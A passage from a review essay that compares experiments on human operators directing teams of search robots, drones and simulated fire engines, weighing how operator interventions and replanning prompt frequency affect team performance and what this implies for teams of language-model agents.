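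Participants who switched between robots more often found more victims. Switching accounted for 54 percent of the variation in victims found under mixed control and 37 percent under manual control. This is surprising if every change of task wastes some of a commander's attention. Wang and Lewis suggest that switching gave participants more chances to look at an area before a moving robot had passed it. People who were quick with the controls may also have switched more and found more victims, without one causing the other.

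Wang and Lewis think the 2005 firefighting plans were too complex, and the engines' jobs too dependent on one another, for the volunteers to follow. Their own robots mostly had to avoid exploring the same places. If an operator sent one robot into a side room, the other two could keep searching, whereas fire engines often needed one another's help. A robot also went back to exploring by itself when the operator finished with it, but DEFACTO had no similar way to hand fires on the commander's list back to the agents.

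This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because the robots' jobs were equally independent in every run. Researchers could test it by adding victims who need two robots at once and checking whether the operators' interventions then become harmful.

### Four vehicles and an obedient operator

In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues at MIT gave one operator four simulated vehicles: a helicopter-type drone, a fixed-wing drone, a boat and an armed drone. The team had to search an area for moving targets, track those it found and destroy the hostile ones.

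The vehicles divided the tasks among themselves by auction. Each bid according to how much a task would improve its own plan, and the highest bidder got the task. This method is stronger than DEFACTO's tokens because it compares the vehicles before assigning the task. The operator decided which tasks the plan should include and could add places to search, but did not choose the vehicle for each task. This was similar to the exercises in Herndon, except that here the operator could change the plan during the mission.

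A person had to approve every weapon launch, so the researchers did not test the team without an operator. Their baseline was an "obedient" operator who accepted every plan the software proposed and never added a search. One person played this role in 27 trials and usually responded within half a second. The other operators had time to disagree and changed about 30 percent of the plans.

| Measure | Operators who changed plans, compared with the obedient operator |
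|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30 percent more, but no clear difference when new plans came every two minutes |
| Targets found | Over 20 percent more in every condition, and up to 50 percent more |
| Time targets were tracked | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No clear difference (p = 0.974) |

The pattern fits what the software and the operators could each do. The software could plan search routes only a few points ahead, so it could miss a distant unsearched area that an operator could see on the map and send vehicles to. Once the vehicles had found a target, following it required quick and precise calculation, which the operators could do little to improve.

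However, the table includes only nine of the 31 participants, because Cummings, How and colleagues analysed only those who looked at new plans when the software prompted them, as the instructions required. These nine also performed better than the other 22, so the results show how much good operators who follow the procedure can help, rather than what a typical participant would contribute.

Omitting the other 22 could change the conclusion. For example, if the nine found 20 percent more targets than the obedient operator and the other 22 found on average just over 8 percent fewer, the group as a whole would have had no advantage. In 2005, by contrast, Schurr and colleagues reported results for all three volunteers, including the two who did worse than ten autonomous engines. Their conclusion about large teams would have looked quite different if they had kept only volunteer 2.

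### How often to interrupt the operator

Evidence from the same MIT laboratory was more favourable to the 2005 finding. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) had the software prompt operators to consider a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Rapid replanning could overload the operators and worsen the whole team's performance. Operators who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own also increased their workload and made the vehicles less effective.

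The result on prompt intervals is better evidence of a cause than the result on ignored prompts, because the researchers set the intervals, while the operators chose whether to ignore the prompts. Operators who ignored them may have differed from the rest in other ways. For instance, operators with video game experience tended to cooperate more with the software and do better.

Frequent replanning can probably hurt a team even when the operator isn't overloaded. In the experiment with the obedient operator, the team also tended to search a smaller area when new plans came more often, although that operator hardly had to think. Cummings, How and colleagues suggest that frequent plans left less time for searching, because the vehicles searched when they had no other task and each new plan could give them one. A team of fire engines could have a similar problem if each new set of orders interrupted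 work in progress, even if the commander never felt rushed.

The follow-up study *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) let operators change the interval between prompts by turning a dial on the screen. The 29 operators each completed three 15-minute sessions, which began with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. They could choose any interval from one second to six minutes, or turn the prompts off, and they changed the setting in 62 percent of the sessions. They generally had trouble waiting as long as two minutes.

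Teams found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time in sessions that began with prompts every 30 seconds. They destroyed the most hostile targets in sessions that began with prompts every 45 seconds. All these differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). The dial helped operators keep their workload steady but did not improve the team's overall performance.

It is hard to say why the 30-second start did harm. More human decisions or more work can't easily explain it, because the operators had about the same workload in all three kinds of session and, on average, actually looked at new plans about equally often. The alerts may have distracted them from the vehicles, or differences between the missions may have contributed. Sixteen of the 29 operators had also taken part in an earlier experiment with the same simulation, so the follow-up was not a fully independent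 check.

Neither experiment included a team that worked without an operator. The results support the idea that a team can ask a person for too many decisions, but a team with badly timed prompts might still do better than one with no operator.

### Small teams and different jobs

None of these experiments changed the number of agents, so they can't test the fall in performance from four engines to six, or show whether an operator who helps three robots would harm a team of ten. The robot and vehicle teams that did better with a person are consistent with the 2005 results for four engines and do not contradict the results for ten.

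The people in these experiments also had an advantage over the agents because they could recognise a victim, judge whether a beam had jammed, or notice that a distant area needed searching. The DEFACTO volunteers, by contrast, mostly did the same job as the agents. If that explains the difference, a commander of ten engines might be more useful looking for trapped civilians than assigning engines. To test this, the same people would have to do both jobs, with teams of four and ten, and be scored on lives as well as buildings.

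### What changes with language-model agents

The robots and vehicles in these experiments used planning software with fixed rules. A commander could tell an agent built on a language model to protect a substation because a hospital depends on it, and the agent could use that reason when it chose its next task. But several agents might interpret the same sentence differently. If two engines took "protect the hospital" to mean the building and a third took it to mean the power supply, the order could split the team even though none of them refused it.

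A team would still differ from a single system. Someone using a single language model can read each answer before acting on it. A commander of ten agents would have to read ten sets of messages, and perhaps the messages the agents sent one another, while the fires spread. Clear explanations would help only if the commander had time to read them.

The older results therefore can't show whether people help or harm teams of language-model agents. A direct test would give teams of four and ten such agents the same fires, with and without a human commander. It would need many runs, because the agents might choose differently each time in identical circumstances. It should also include a conventional planner that assigns fire engines by auction. If the language-model agents coordinated poorly, almost any commander could improve their score, but the team might still save fewer buildings than the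 planner alone.
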